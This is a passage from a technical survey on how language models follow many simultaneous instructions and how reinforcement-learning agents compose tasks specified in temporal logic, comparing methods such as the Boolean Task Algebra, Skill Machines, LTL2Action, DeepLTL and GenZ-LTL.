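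On StyleMBPP, GPT-4o's per-rule rate stayed between 0.92 and 0.94, but its full compliance fell from 0.93 with one rule to 0.68 with six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's full compliance fell from 0.96 to 0.01, even though its per-rule rate with six rules was still 0.80. If Claude had followed each rule independently at that rate, its full compliance would have been 0.26 (0.80⁶). The discrepancy is explained by the limit on line length, which Claude followed 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time alongside the other five. Full compliance can't be higher than the rate for the worst rule. Gemini 1.5 Pro's compliance with the line-length limit fell from 99% to 20%.

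The licence notice may be the cause. In its usual layout, one line of the MIT licence has 78 characters, so adding a comment sign and a space in front of it exceeds the limit of 79. The share of solutions that passed the test cases stayed fairly stable as rules accumulated, so the models did not become worse at programming.

### Predicting full compliance

Fifteen kinds of rule can form 3,003 different sets of five, including sets whose rules are incompatible. To avoid testing them all, Harada and colleagues tried to predict full compliance from a sample. Their simplest successful method is a logistic regression on the number of rules, P(all) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bk)), where k is the number of rules and a and b are fitted to the data. The prediction does not depend on which rules a prompt contains.

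They compared it with two versions of the product rule. The first multiplies the rates at which a model follows each rule when given that rule alone. The second uses the rates at which the model follows each rule in prompts with k rules. The table gives the mean absolute error over six models, with full compliance measured from 0 to 1.

| Method | ManyIFEval, k = 5 | ManyIFEval, k = 10 | StyleMBPP, k = 3 | StyleMBPP, k = 6 |
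|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of rates measured alone | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Product of rates measured at k | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression on k | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The product rule predicts well when compliance rates are measured with the right number of rules present (k), but poorly when they are measured with each rule alone. The poor predictions therefore come mostly from rates changing as rules are added, and are little evidence of whether failures are independent once several rules are present.

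The regression was tested on unseen combinations of rules only at five rules in ManyIFEval and three in StyleMBPP. Training and test prompts never shared a task, but at other rule counts they could share a combination, and StyleMBPP has only one possible combination of six rules. The errors for unseen combinations are therefore 0.04 in ManyIFEval and 0.06 in StyleMBPP, and they concern averages over many prompts. A regression that uses only k gives the same forecast for an easy set of five rules as for a hard one. Adding the identities of the rules reduced the errors slightly, to 0.03 and 0.05.

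Forecasting for larger k is harder. The regression missed the ten-rule figure by 0.15 on average when trained on prompts with up to five rules, and by 0.03 when trained on prompts with up to nine. About 50 tasks for each value of k were enough for stable estimates.

### Programs and judge models as verifiers

All these figures depend on a judge deciding whether each rule was kept, and in many benchmarks the judge is another language model. To see what difference this makes, Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge ManyIFEval answers that a program had already checked. The program's scores for these answers match the scores reported for GPT-4o in the main results, so GPT-4o had apparently written the answers it judged.

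| Rules | Full compliance, program | Full compliance, judge model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.574 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.213 | 0.657 |

Doubling the number of rules cut full compliance by almost two thirds according to the program, but by only a fifth according to the judge model. A judge's mistakes compound across rules, as a writer's do. Under the product rule, the judge's score of 0.657 on ten rules corresponds to a per-rule compliance rate of 0.96, while the program's score of 0.213 corresponds to 0.86. This would mean that the judge overlooked about seven in ten broken rules.

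GPT-4o is an old judge, and newer ones may well be better at counting bullet points. But no program can check their verdicts on rules about tone or audience. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same responses to requests of this kind. A model's full-compliance rate varied by 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the judge, although all three judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. Even the two judges with the highest agreement disagreed on about one judged item in 18.

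Programs check compliance consistently, but they can be wrong. Vasileva audited 55,962 failures that programs had reported in a version of the test with 30 rule types, and found problems with 10.2% of them. Most often, a model had avoided the letter "j" as instructed, but then used it in a note saying that it had avoided "j". In other cases the program counted the full stop after a list number as the end of a sentence. Scoring only the text inside answer tags removes about 80% of these errors. Programs can also be too lenient. Of the responses that passed a rule requiring code blocks, 82% contained empty ones.

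### Success, violation and neither

Researchers who train agents on temporal formulas usually score the formula as a whole, so their success rate is a full-compliance rate. They rarely report a rate for each rule, but they distinguish between two ways of failing. Guo and colleagues report the share of trajectories that satisfy the formula, the share that violate it, and the share that do neither before the time limit.

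Once the warehouse robot enters the red zone, the trial counts as a violation no matter how much longer it runs. A robot that has stayed out of the zone but still has the crate at the time limit might have delivered it with another hundred steps. A longer limit could turn that trial into a success, but it could also turn it into a violation by giving the robot more time to stray into the red zone.

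Two agents with similarly poor success rates can therefore fail for different reasons. On one formula in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the LTL2Action agent succeeded in 3% of trials, violated the formula in 2%, and ran out of time in 95%. On another, it succeeded in 8% and violated the formula in 49%. More time might help with the first formula, but the agent needs a safer policy for the second. A low violation rate is not good evidence by itself either, since a robot that never moves will stay out of the red zone.

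The average number of steps to success can also mislead, because it leaves out failed trials. On one formula, the rival system DeepLTL averaged 328 steps and GenZ-LTL averaged 380, but DeepLTL succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 99% for GenZ-LTL. DeepLTL may look faster partly because it fails the trials that take longest.

Some tasks never end, such as repeatedly visiting the blue and green zones while avoiding red, so no finite trial can complete them. Guo and colleagues ran trials of these tasks for ten times the training length. They reported how often the agent violated the formula and, in trials without a violation, how many rounds it completed.

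A finished text either follows a rule or breaks it. If a required citation is missing at the end, for example, the text has broken the rule. But a language model can reach its token limit before it finishes. In one setting with reasoning switched on, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B fell into repetitive loops and used up its token allowance on 73% of tasks. They count empty and truncated responses as failures.

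### What else changes as k grows

A downward curve over k may partly reflect things other than the number of rules.

To check whether prompts with more rules also contain harder rules, Vasileva scored each rule by how often models follow it when it is given alone. Average difficulty did not differ significantly between prompts with few rules and prompts with many.

Filtering also changes the mix of easy and hard rules in a test. Rule sets that contain a contradiction must be removed, and Xu and colleagues also discarded every task that a strong model failed to solve in eight attempts. In their results, the average per-rule rate rises from 33% with one rule to 40% with two. This is probably because a very hard rule was more likely to pass the filter alone than combined with another rule, which left more of the very hard rules in the one-rule tasks. A second rule is unlikely to make the first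 one easier.

Pooling strong and weak models makes failures look more clustered than they are. Suppose one model keeps each of ten rules with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.55, independently in both cases. Their full-compliance rates are 0.60 and 0.003, which average 0.30. Their average per-rule rate is 0.75, which would give a full-compliance rate of only 0.75¹⁰, or 0.06, if failures were independent. Someone who saw only the pooled figures would conclude that the failures were strongly dependent. To avoid this, Vasileva calculates correlations for each model separately before combining them. Pooling easy and hard tasks has the same effect, and Xu and colleagues use this to explain why their models' full-compliance rates exceed the product rule's prediction by 3 points with two rules and 6 with three.

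More rules often mean longer outputs. Every extra sentence is another chance to use a forbidden word, and a model that reasons at length about twelve rules may hit its token limit before it finishes the answer. When Vasileva raised the limit for Claude 4.7 Opus from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model moved from tenth place to second out of fifteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro put its answer inside the required tags only 47% of the time. Otherwise the program scored the entire response, including any reasoning, so a response could fail many rules just because its answer wasn't inside the tags.

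## Whether the value of a conjunction can be computed from its parts

Twenty rules can form more than a million combinations, too many to train an agent on one by one. If the value of "A and B" could be calculated from the values of A and B, an agent that had learned a value function for each rule separately could follow both together without training on the combination.

### Why ordinary values fail

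Suppose an agent moves along a corridor. A blue ball lies two steps to its left, a red cube three steps to its left, and a red ball six steps to its right. Each step gives a reward of -0.1. The agent can walk past objects, and picking one up ends the episode, with a reward of 2 if the object fits the task and 0 otherwise. The agent has learned two tasks, "pick up something red" and "pick up a ball", and now has to pick up something that is both red and a ball.

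The obvious method is to score each action by the smaller of its two values.

| First step | Value for "red" | Value for "ball" | Minimum | True value for "red and ball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| right | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Taking the minimum sends the agent left, where there is no red ball. Once there, it never picks anything up. When it is at the blue ball, picking it up has a minimum of 0, because a blue ball is worthless for "red", while a step towards the cube has a minimum of 1.8. At the cube the reverse is true, so the agent walks back and forth between the two objects.

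Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) explain in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary value function only measures how good a state is with respect to the nearest goal. After a step to the right, for instance, the agent would still do best on either task by turning back. Both columns of values would be the same if the red ball were ten steps away or missing, so the agent could not work out the ball's location from them with any formula.

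The value of an "or" task can be computed from the ordinary values of its parts. The best plan for getting something that is red or a ball is the better of the two separate plans, so its value is the maximum of their values. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Will it Blend?* for tasks with actions whose outcome is certain and rewards that differ only in the states that end an episode.

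Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound for "and" that holds even when actions have random results. If the combined reward at each step is the smaller of the two separate rewards, the combined value can't exceed the smaller of the two separate values. An agent learning the combined task can lower any estimate that exceeds this bound. A lower bound takes extra training, because the amount by which the combined value could fall below the smaller separate value is itself the value function of another task.

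### Averaging soft values

An earlier approach, in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018), was to average the values. The paper trains agents that are rewarded for randomness as well as success. Such an agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α sets the weight given to randomness. Averaging two of these "soft" Q-functions gives a policy proportional to √(π₁π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the original policies. An action is therefore likely only if neither original policy gives it a probability near zero.

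Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to stack Lego blocks with a real robot arm and another to avoid an obstacle, then combined the two. They ran all three policies ten times each with the obstacle in the way. The stacking policy hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in three of the ten trials. The avoidance policy never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials. In simulation, they combined a policy for pushing a cylinder to a given x position with one for a given y position. The combined policies' average errors on three targets were 0.09 to 0.15, compared with 0.11 to 0.18 for policies trained directly on the combined task.

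Moving a cylinder to a given x position and moving it to a given y position are easy skills to combine, because the cylinder can be at the right x position with any y position. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the average of the two skills' values is never lower than the true value for the averaged reward. They also prove that it is too high by at most an amount that depends on how much the two policies disagree in future states. For two different deterministic policies that amount is infinite, so the proof puts no limit on the overestimate.

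Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call the averaged value optimistic because it assumes that the agent can earn both returns at once. They built a grid world where this assumption causes errors. In one corner, each rewarding square gave a reward of 1 for one task and 0 for the other. In the opposite corner, each gave 0.75 for both tasks. With equal weights, the first corner is worth 0.5 per step and the second 0.75. But each single-task policy goes to the first corner, and an agent using the averaged values failed to go to the second.

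Hunt and colleagues correct this by learning how much the average overestimates and subtracting it. In principle, the correction recovers the best policy for the averaged reward, but it becomes much harder to estimate with more than two tasks.

Even a perfect solution for the averaged reward may not satisfy the conjunction, because the agent still gets half the reward for an object with only one of the two properties. If the red ball in the corridor were twenty steps away, the agent would get 2 − 2 = 0 for fetching it and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for fetching the blue ball, so under the averaged reward it should take the blue ball.

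### A separate value for every goal

Nangue Tasse and colleagues keep the minimum but apply it to a value function that also takes a goal as an input. A goal is a state in which an episode can end, such as holding the red cube. Their extended value, Q(s, g, a), is the total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then heads for goal g, with a large penalty for ending the episode at any other goal. The function also covers goals that the current task doesn't reward, so an agent learning "ball" also learns how to fetch the cube and that fetching it earns no reward.

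The resulting system, the Boolean Task Algebra, has three rules:

- **A and B:** take the minimum of the two extended values for each goal and action.
- **A or B:** take the maximum.
- **Not A:** add the extended values of two special tasks, one where every goal pays the high reward and one where every goal pays the low reward, then subtract the value for A.

To act, the agent compares all goals and actions and takes the action with the highest value. In the corridor, the extended values for a first step left or right are:

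| Goal | "Red" (left / right) | "Ball" (left / right) | Minimum (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | 1.7 / 1.5 | −0.3 / −0.5 | −0.3 / −0.5 |
| blue ball | −0.2 / −0.4 | 1.8 / 1.6 | −0.2 / −0.4 |
| red ball | 1.2 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 1.4 |

The highest minimum is 1.4, for a step to the right towards the red ball, and it is also the true value.

The proof depends on the fact that the best route to a given goal is the same in every task. An extended value is the sum of the rewards along that route, G, and the reward at the goal, r. Since G is the same for both tasks, min(G + r₁, G + r₂) = G + min(r₁, r₂), which is the extended value of the conjunction. The argument needs several assumptions:

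- All tasks have the same states and actions, and every action has one certain result. With random results, an agent heading for one goal might end up at another.
- Reaching a goal ends the episode, and all tasks share the same set of goals.
- Tasks differ only in their rewards at goals. If they also differed along the way, the best route to a goal could depend on the task.

Tasks obey all the laws of Boolean logic only if the reward for each goal is also limited to two possible amounts, but the three rules give correct values without this restriction.

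These assumptions restrict what "and" can mean. Because an episode ends at a single goal, the conjunction requires one final state that is acceptable to both tasks. In temporal logic this is F (*red* ∧ *ball*), not F *red* ∧ F *ball*. The algebra also can't express "stay out of the red zone", because that rule applies to the route and not only to the final state.

Within these limits, an agent can solve many tasks after learning only a few. In a grid of four rooms with one goal each, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained an agent on two base tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. With the three rules, it could then solve all 16 tasks that the four goals allow. "Top and left" led to the top-left room, and "neither top nor left" led to the bottom-right room, which neither base task had rewarded. With 40 goals, the agent needed seven base tasks, while the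 method of van Niekerk and colleagues, which uses only "or", needed 40. Each extended value function took more samples to learn than an ordinary one, by a constant factor.

They also tested a video game in which the agent sees only an image of the screen. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares without further training. In the four-room grid, they then relaxed the assumptions by making the agent slip at random, adding rewards along the way and letting tasks end in different states. Most of the policies were still optimal or nearly so.

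### Conjunction as a list of goals

In the corridor table, the red ball has the same values under both tasks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, show more generally that, for any goal, a task's extended value function has only two possible forms. If the task rewards the goal, its values for that goal are the same as in the task that rewards every goal. Otherwise, they are the same as in the task that rewards none. An earlier paper by Nangue Tasse's group had noticed this, but Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove it and work out its consequences.

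An agent therefore has to learn only two extended value functions, however many goals there are. To solve "A and B", a program intersects the two tasks' lists of rewarded goals. It then copies the values for goals on both lists from one function, and the values for all remaining goals from the second function. In the corridor, the lists are {red cube, red ball} and {blue ball, red ball}, so their intersection is {red ball}.

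Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared this method with the original one in grids with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both eventually reached the optimal policy, but the new method needed fewer training steps and combined tasks faster. In the video game, the original method needed fewer steps per value function, but more in total because it had to train more functions. The original method's extra base tasks did not improve final performance in any environment.

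The methods also differ when the agent sometimes slips in a random direction. With 16 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, the original method earned 0.51 less reward than the new one on tasks where 20–40% of the terms were negated, and 1.34 less where 60–80% were. These gaps are large, since reaching a rewarded goal earned 2. They probably arise because the original method computes a negation by adding and subtracting three imperfect estimates, whereas the new one intersects lists, which introduces no error. In the video game, where only one task involved a negation, slipping affected both methods equally.

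The goal-set result shows that the algebra composes very little. The agent learns only how to reach each goal in its environment and the total penalty for getting there. For any goal the agent can reach, the two learned functions differ only by a constant, the gap between the high and low rewards. Combining the rules only requires comparing lists of goals, which needs no learning and is as reliable for twenty rules as for two. If the lists have no goal in common, the program can also detect, before the agent moves, that the request is impossible.

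One advantage of the original method, taking the minimum, is that it works even if nobody has written down which goals each task rewards, because an agent that learned the tasks from reward alone has that information in its value functions. Neither method tests whether an agent can balance two rules that affect the same journey, because the assumptions exclude such rules. The algebra's success is therefore weak evidence that learned skills combine well in general.

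### When actions have uncertain results

The separation into goals fails when actions have random results. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this with an environment that has one starting state and an action for every non-empty set of goals. Each action takes the agent to a random goal in its set and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size. Reaching a wanted goal gives a reward of 1.

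Suppose there are four goals. Task A accepts goals 1, 2 and 3, and task B accepts goals 1, 2 and 4, so their conjunction accepts goals 1 and 2.

| Action's set | Probability of a wanted goal | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.67 | 0.056 | 0.61 |

The best action is {1, 2}, but an agent using extended values would not choose it. When it heads for goal 1, it treats landing on goal 2 as a serious failure, although goal 2 is just as good. It therefore gives up more reward for the certainty of {1} or {2} and earns only 0.5.

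The same reasoning applies to every set of wanted goals, and each set has its own best action. With n goals there are 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, or 1,023 for ten goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that in the worst case, no method can compose optimally from the values of a small number of policies.

Their environment is an extreme case because it has as many actions as sets of goals. A robot that can move in four directions and occasionally slips has far fewer ways to gamble between goals. In the grid experiments, both methods stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it as slips became more frequent.

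### Skill Machines: adding time

Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022), in *Skill Machines*, extend the algebra to temporal formulas. Suppose an agent has to fetch coffee and then take it to the office without breaking any decorations. The method has four steps:

1. A program translates the formula into an automaton and gives a reward of 1 to the transitions that complete the task.
2. It plans over the automaton to find the most valuable transition from each state, as well as the transitions with no value, such as breaking a decoration.
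3. For each automaton state, it uses the algebra to build a value function for making the best transition while avoiding the worthless ones.
4. The agent follows that value function until the automaton changes state, then switches to the next one.

The original algebra can't express rules about the route, such as avoiding decorations. Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this by recording in the agent's state whether it has hit a decoration during the current stage. Reaching the coffee without hitting a decoration is then a different goal from reaching it after hitting one. This turns the rule about the route into a condition on the final state, which the program can combine with other conditions in the usual way.

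The drawback is a larger set of goals. Each combination of propositions and records counts as a separate goal, so the ten propositions and one record in the office environment allow up to 2¹¹, or 2,048, goals. Many of these never occur, and the agent learns only about those it encounters. Still, the method moves the combinations from the list of tasks to the list of goals rather than eliminating them.

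If actions are deterministic and the agent can make every transition from anywhere, the method is guaranteed to complete any satisfiable task, but it may do so inefficiently because it optimises each stage separately. For example, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one is on the way to the office.

In the office environment, the agent performed near-optimally on four tasks without training on any of them. Ordinary Q-learning never learned the longest task, which involved delivering mail and coffee and then patrolling four rooms. In a video game, results were close to optimal on average, but small errors in the learned skills sometimes added up and caused the agent to fail the hardest tasks, such as collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares.

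The guarantee can fail badly when some transitions are impossible. Nangue Tasse and colleagues gave the agent the task F *office* ∧ (¬*office* U *coffee*), or reaching the office but not before getting coffee. In the automaton, the quickest way to finish is to be at the office and the coffee machine at once. No such place existed, so the agent failed completely. The request for the warehouse robot to deliver the crate, but not before visiting the blue zone, has the same form and would lead to the same mistake if the loading bay and the blue zone don't overlap.

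With further training on the office task, the agent learned the optimal policy. The original plan failed because it was based only on the automaton, whereas a policy that takes whole formulas as input can learn from experience which shortcuts its environment allows.

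## How agents are conditioned on temporal-logic formulas

A policy that takes whole formulas as input has to translate the operators "and", "eventually" and "until" into actions. Six systems published between 2021 and 2026 do this, and they differ mainly in how they divide the work between a conventional program that applies fixed rules of logic and a neural network that learns from reward.

The formula F *a* ∧ (¬*c* U *b*) illustrates the differences. In LetterWorld, a common test environment, the agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each on two squares. To satisfy the formula, the agent must step on an *a* at some point and reach a *b* before it touches any *c*. After reaching a *b*, it can step on *c* squares without violating the formula. No square has more than one letter, so the agent can't reach *a* and *b* in the same step.

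### Rewriting the formula after each step

LTL2Action, the system of Vaezipoor and colleagues, uses a procedure called progression. It takes the formula and the current label and returns the formula that the rest of the trip has to satisfy. For simple conditions p and q, it works like this:

- F p becomes true if p holds now. Otherwise it stays F p.
- p U q becomes true if q holds now. If only p holds, it stays p U q. If neither holds, it becomes false.
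- For a conjunction, the program rewrites each part and joins the results.

| Agent steps on | F *a* becomes | ¬*c* U *b* becomes | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | true | ¬*c* U *b* | ¬*c* U *b* |
| *b* | F *a* | true | F *a* |
| *c* | F *a* | false | false |
| anything else | F *a* | ¬*c* U *b* | the original formula |

If the agent reaches *a* first, it still has to reach *b* without touching *c*. If it reaches *b* first, it only has to reach *a*. The agent can therefore face only five formulas: the original, these two remainders, "true" and "false". These match the five states of the task's automaton.

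Progression involves no learning and is always correct as long as the labels are right. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses only the current state and the rewritten formula gets as much reward as the best policy that uses the full history.

In an earlier design, the network does this itself. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, train one small recurrent network for each operator and each proposition, then connect copies of them to match the formula's structure. The example has seven parts (∧, F, *a*, U, ¬, *c* and *b*), so it becomes seven connected networks. Each has its own memory, and together they have to learn from reward that *c* stops mattering after *b*.

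LTL2Action gives a reward only when the formula becomes "true" or "false", which restricts it to tasks that finish in finite time. For example, GF *b* requires the agent to visit *b* infinitely often. A visit satisfies the current F *b*, but G still requires another, so the rewritten formula is GF *b* again. The reward is therefore 0 at every step, and the agent gets no signal to learn from.

Four of the later systems avoid this problem by using Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite sequence if the sequence takes it through an accepting state infinitely often. Each visit to an accepting state counts as progress, so a designer can reward the agent for it.

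### Letting a network read the rules

LTL2Action passes the rewritten formula to a graph neural network, which sends vectors along the connections of the formula's syntax tree. In the example, ∧ is at the top with F and U below it. F leads to *a*, and U leads to ¬ on the left and *b* on the right, with *c* below ¬. Each node starts with a vector for its symbol and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of the nodes below, so information about *c* takes three rounds to reach the top through ¬ and U. The top node's vector then represents the whole formula, and the policy combines it with the view of the grid to choose an action.

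The network uses different weights for left and right branches, because ¬*c* U *b* and *b* U ¬*c* mean different things. It also does this for ∧, so it has to learn from training that the order of a conjunction doesn't matter, along with everything else that ∧ requires. In LTL2Action, a program removes the finished parts of a formula, but the network combines the parts that remain.

Learning logic and navigation together is hard, so Vaezipoor and colleagues train the formula reader first, in an environment with no grid. Each action there makes one proposition true, and the agent earns the most reward by turning the formula into "true" in as few steps as possible. The example formula takes two actions, *a* and *b*, in either order.

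The choice of training formulas also matters. Kuo and colleagues found that random formulas were mostly trivial and that a single sequence of symbols often satisfied the majority of them, so an agent could do well without using the formula. In their symbol-only environment, they discarded any formula that accepted more than 0.0001% of possible sequences. They also generated variants of the remaining formulas and rejected any variant that accepted more than 10% of the sequences satisfying the original.

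RAD-embeddings, Yalcinkaya and colleagues' system, also uses a network to combine the rules, but it represents each rule as a small automaton. The example becomes a two-state automaton for F *a* and a three-state one for ¬*c* U *b* (waiting, done, failed). After every step, a program moves each automaton to its new state and removes the parts that no longer matter. Each automaton's current state connects to a shared node labelled AND. A graph network passes information backwards from later states to the current ones and then to the AND node, whose final vector of 32 numbers represents the task.

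The automaton encodes the meaning of U, so the network does not have to learn it. The network still has to learn what the AND node implies for behaviour, because the quickest way to satisfy one automaton may violate the other, for example if the shortest path to *a* crosses a *c*.

"RAD" stands for "reach-avoid derived" and describes the automata used in pretraining. There are infinitely many automata and no neutral way to sample them, but every path through an automaton is a series of steps that each require reaching the next state while avoiding symbols that lead elsewhere. Yalcinkaya and colleagues generate random chains of these steps, then change some transitions at random, which can create shortcuts and loops. A pretraining task joins up to five of these automata, with up to ten states each. As in LTL2Action, pretraining doesn't use a real environment. Afterwards the encoder can stay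 fixed while the policy learns to move. Without pretraining, policies barely learned the LetterWorld tasks.

This procedure does not guarantee that the resulting vector represents the task correctly. A follow-up from the same group, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses a training method that does guarantee this, and finds that correct embeddings lead to better policies. It also runs one round of message passing per automaton state, whereas the original used a fixed number of rounds, which may be too few for information from the far end of a long task to reach the AND node.

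### Replacing "and" with a choice of paths

A program can also remove the conjunction before any network sees it. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, translate the formula into a Büchi automaton and search it for every path to success. The example has two:

| Path | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| *a* first | reach *a*, avoid *b* and *c* | reach *b*, avoid *c* |
| *b* first | reach *b*, avoid *a* and *c* | reach *a*, avoid nothing |

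Each path initially forbids the letter that would switch the automaton to the other path. This is stricter than necessary, since an agent on its way to *a* loses nothing by stepping on a *b*. DeepLTL therefore keeps a prohibition only if breaking it would lower the expected reward by at least a chosen threshold. In the example, usually only *c* would remain forbidden.

The policy receives one path at a time, as a sequence of sets to reach and sets to avoid. A network turns each set into a vector by adding up the vectors of its members, so their order doesn't matter. A second, recurrent network processes the sequence from last step to first, because the first step matters most for what the agent does now. A value function estimates how well each path would go from the agent's current position, and the agent follows the path with the highest estimate. The agent chooses again whenever the automaton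 changes state.

The program thus does all the logical combining. The network learns to follow a sequence of steps and to judge which sequence is most promising. It trains on random sequences, not formulas. In each episode, the agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for entering a forbidden set. Training starts with single-letter sequences and moves to longer ones with prohibitions once the agent does well.

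Listing paths takes a lot of computation when the agent can follow the rules in any order. An agent that has to visit n zones can do so in n! orders, which is 6 for three zones but more than 3.6 million for ten. Abate and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, the number of paths approaches 2.7 times the factorial of the number of automaton states.

A single step can also take a long list to describe, because DeepLTL represents a step by the labels that complete it. In LetterWorld, "reach *a*" corresponds to one label. But if all twelve letters could be true in any combination, the transition from the original formula to ¬*c* U *b* would cover every label that contains *a* but neither *b* nor *c*, a total of 2⁹ = 512 labels.

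StructLTL, the system of Jackermeier and colleagues, compresses such a list into the shortest equivalent formula, here *a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ ¬*c*, using a standard algorithm from circuit design. A network then encodes the formula. Each proposition has a learned vector, and a learned transformation represents "not". For conditions joined by "and", the network adds their vectors and transforms the sum. It then combines the resulting vectors the same way for alternatives joined by "or". The order of addition doesn't matter, so *a* ∧ ¬*b* and ¬*b* ∧ *a* always get the same vector.

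StructLTL uses a program to combine the rules over time and a network to combine the conditions that must hold at the same moment. Jackermeier and colleagues hope that an agent that has learned to achieve *a* and *b* separately can use both skills to achieve *a* ∧ *b*.

StructLTL uses attention to take later steps into account. It adds information from later steps to the vector for the current step, using learned weights and a fixed penalty that grows with a step's distance from the current one. An agent on the "*a* first" path can then prefer the *a* square closer to a *b*. Training uses random sequences of at most two steps. In the navigation environment, the agent moves to a harder stage after succeeding in 90% or 95% of its last 256 attempts.

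### One subgoal at a time

GenZ-LTL, by Guo and colleagues, also searches the automaton for paths but gives the policy only the next step. At the start of the example, the program gives the agent a choice of two subgoals: reach *a* while avoiding *c*, or reach *b* while avoiding *c*. The agent pursues the one with the better value but can abandon it once the time limit passes. If it reaches *a* first, the next subgoal is *b*, still avoiding *c*. If it reaches *b* first, the next is *a*, with nothing to avoid. During training, the program draws subgoals uniformly at random, one after another, until the agent violates one or time runs out.

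GenZ-LTL also changes how the agent learns to avoid things. The other five systems penalise a violation with a reward of −1, so the agent may risk violations to finish faster. Suppose it can pass between two *c* zones and arrive in 100 steps, but touches *c* halfway through in 10% of attempts. A safe detour takes 250 steps. With a discount of 0.998 per step, which Guo and colleagues use for robot navigation, the expected return is about 0.65 for the gap and 0.61 for the detour. An agent that maximises reward will take the gap and break the rule one time in ten. Jackermeier and Abate deliberately accept this kind of trade-off because, in practice, they often prefer a faster policy that is slightly less likely to succeed.

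Guo and colleagues treat avoidance as a hard constraint, since no later success can repair a violation. They train a second value function to estimate the worst violation still to come, which is positive if the agent will enter a forbidden zone and negative if it won't. The policy should maximise reward while keeping this value at or below zero, or make the violation as small as possible where one has become inevitable. This definition rules out the gap between the zones. But in practice, a network estimates the worst violation from sampled trips and a learned weight enforces the limit, so the constraint is only as reliable as those estimates.

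A program also simplifies what the agent sees, so that the network doesn't have to process any logic. With a fixed subgoal, the agent only needs to know which squares to reach and which to avoid, not which letters are on them. For "reach *a*, avoid *c*", the program redraws the LetterWorld grid with the *a* squares marked "reach", the *c* squares marked "avoid" and all the others, including *b*, marked "neutral". It produces the same kind of picture for "reach *b*, avoid *c*", so the agent can use the same skill for both. For a robot with distance sensors, the program merges the readings for all forbidden colours by keeping the shortest distance in each direction.

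Without this reduction, the network would need a long description of the subgoal. The straightforward encoding that Guo and colleagues describe takes n + 2ⁿ bits for n propositions, or 20 bits for four colours and 4,108 for twelve letters. But the reduction requires the agent to observe every proposition through the same kind of sensor, so it does not apply in the warehouse environment of Jackermeier and colleagues, where some propositions, such as "carrying a crate", describe the agent itself rather than a place it can sense.

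### Scoring each possible event

SemLTL, a system by Abate and colleagues, combines progression with Büchi automata. It labels each automaton state with the formula that remains to be satisfied, and builds each state only when the agent reaches it. For tasks that can finish, these labels are the same formulas that LTL2Action tracks. LTL2Action trains a graph network to interpret the formulas, whereas SemLTL uses a program to compute a set of scores from them.

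The main score, trueness, estimates how close the agent is to finishing. The formula F *a* ∧ (¬*c* U *b*) starts at 0.25 because it is a conjunction of two temporal parts. For each letter, the program calculates how the score would change if the agent stepped on that letter.

| Event | Formula left | Trueness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | ¬*c* U *b* | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| *b* | F *a* | 0.5 | +0.25 |
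| *c* | false | 0 | −0.25 |
| anything else | unchanged | 0.25 | 0 |

The policy network receives these changes as input, effectively a list of what helps or hurts, and learns to act on them.

Trueness does not detect contradictions such as F *r* ∧ G ¬*r*, but the changes in the score partly make up for this. Stepping on *r* would make the formula false and lower the score by 0.25, and no other event would raise the score, so the agent gets no misleading sign of progress. With one more rule, it can get one. F *a* ∧ F *r* ∧ G ¬*r* scores 0.125, and reaching *a* raises the score to 0.25, which looks like progress even though no agent can complete the task.

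The changes also cover only the next event, so SemLTL adds a score for each pair of letters that measures how often the second letter appears among the ways to satisfy what remains of the formula after the first. In the example, the pair (*a*, *b*) scores 1 because the agent always needs a *b* after *a*. The score considers only how an "until" rule ends, so the warning about *c* has to come from trueness.

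For tasks that never end, SemLTL tracks a second formula. With GF *b*, the main formula never changes, but the second one, F *b*, becomes true each time the agent visits *b*. The automaton then passes through an accepting state, the agent earns a reward, and the second formula resets.

At the start of the example, the six policies therefore receive very different inputs:

| System | Input to the policy | What combines the two rules |
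|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | the formula's syntax tree | a network |
| RAD-embeddings | two automata joined at an AND node | a network |
| DeepLTL | one path, as sets to reach and avoid | a program |
| StructLTL | one path, as short formulas | a program across steps, a network within each step |
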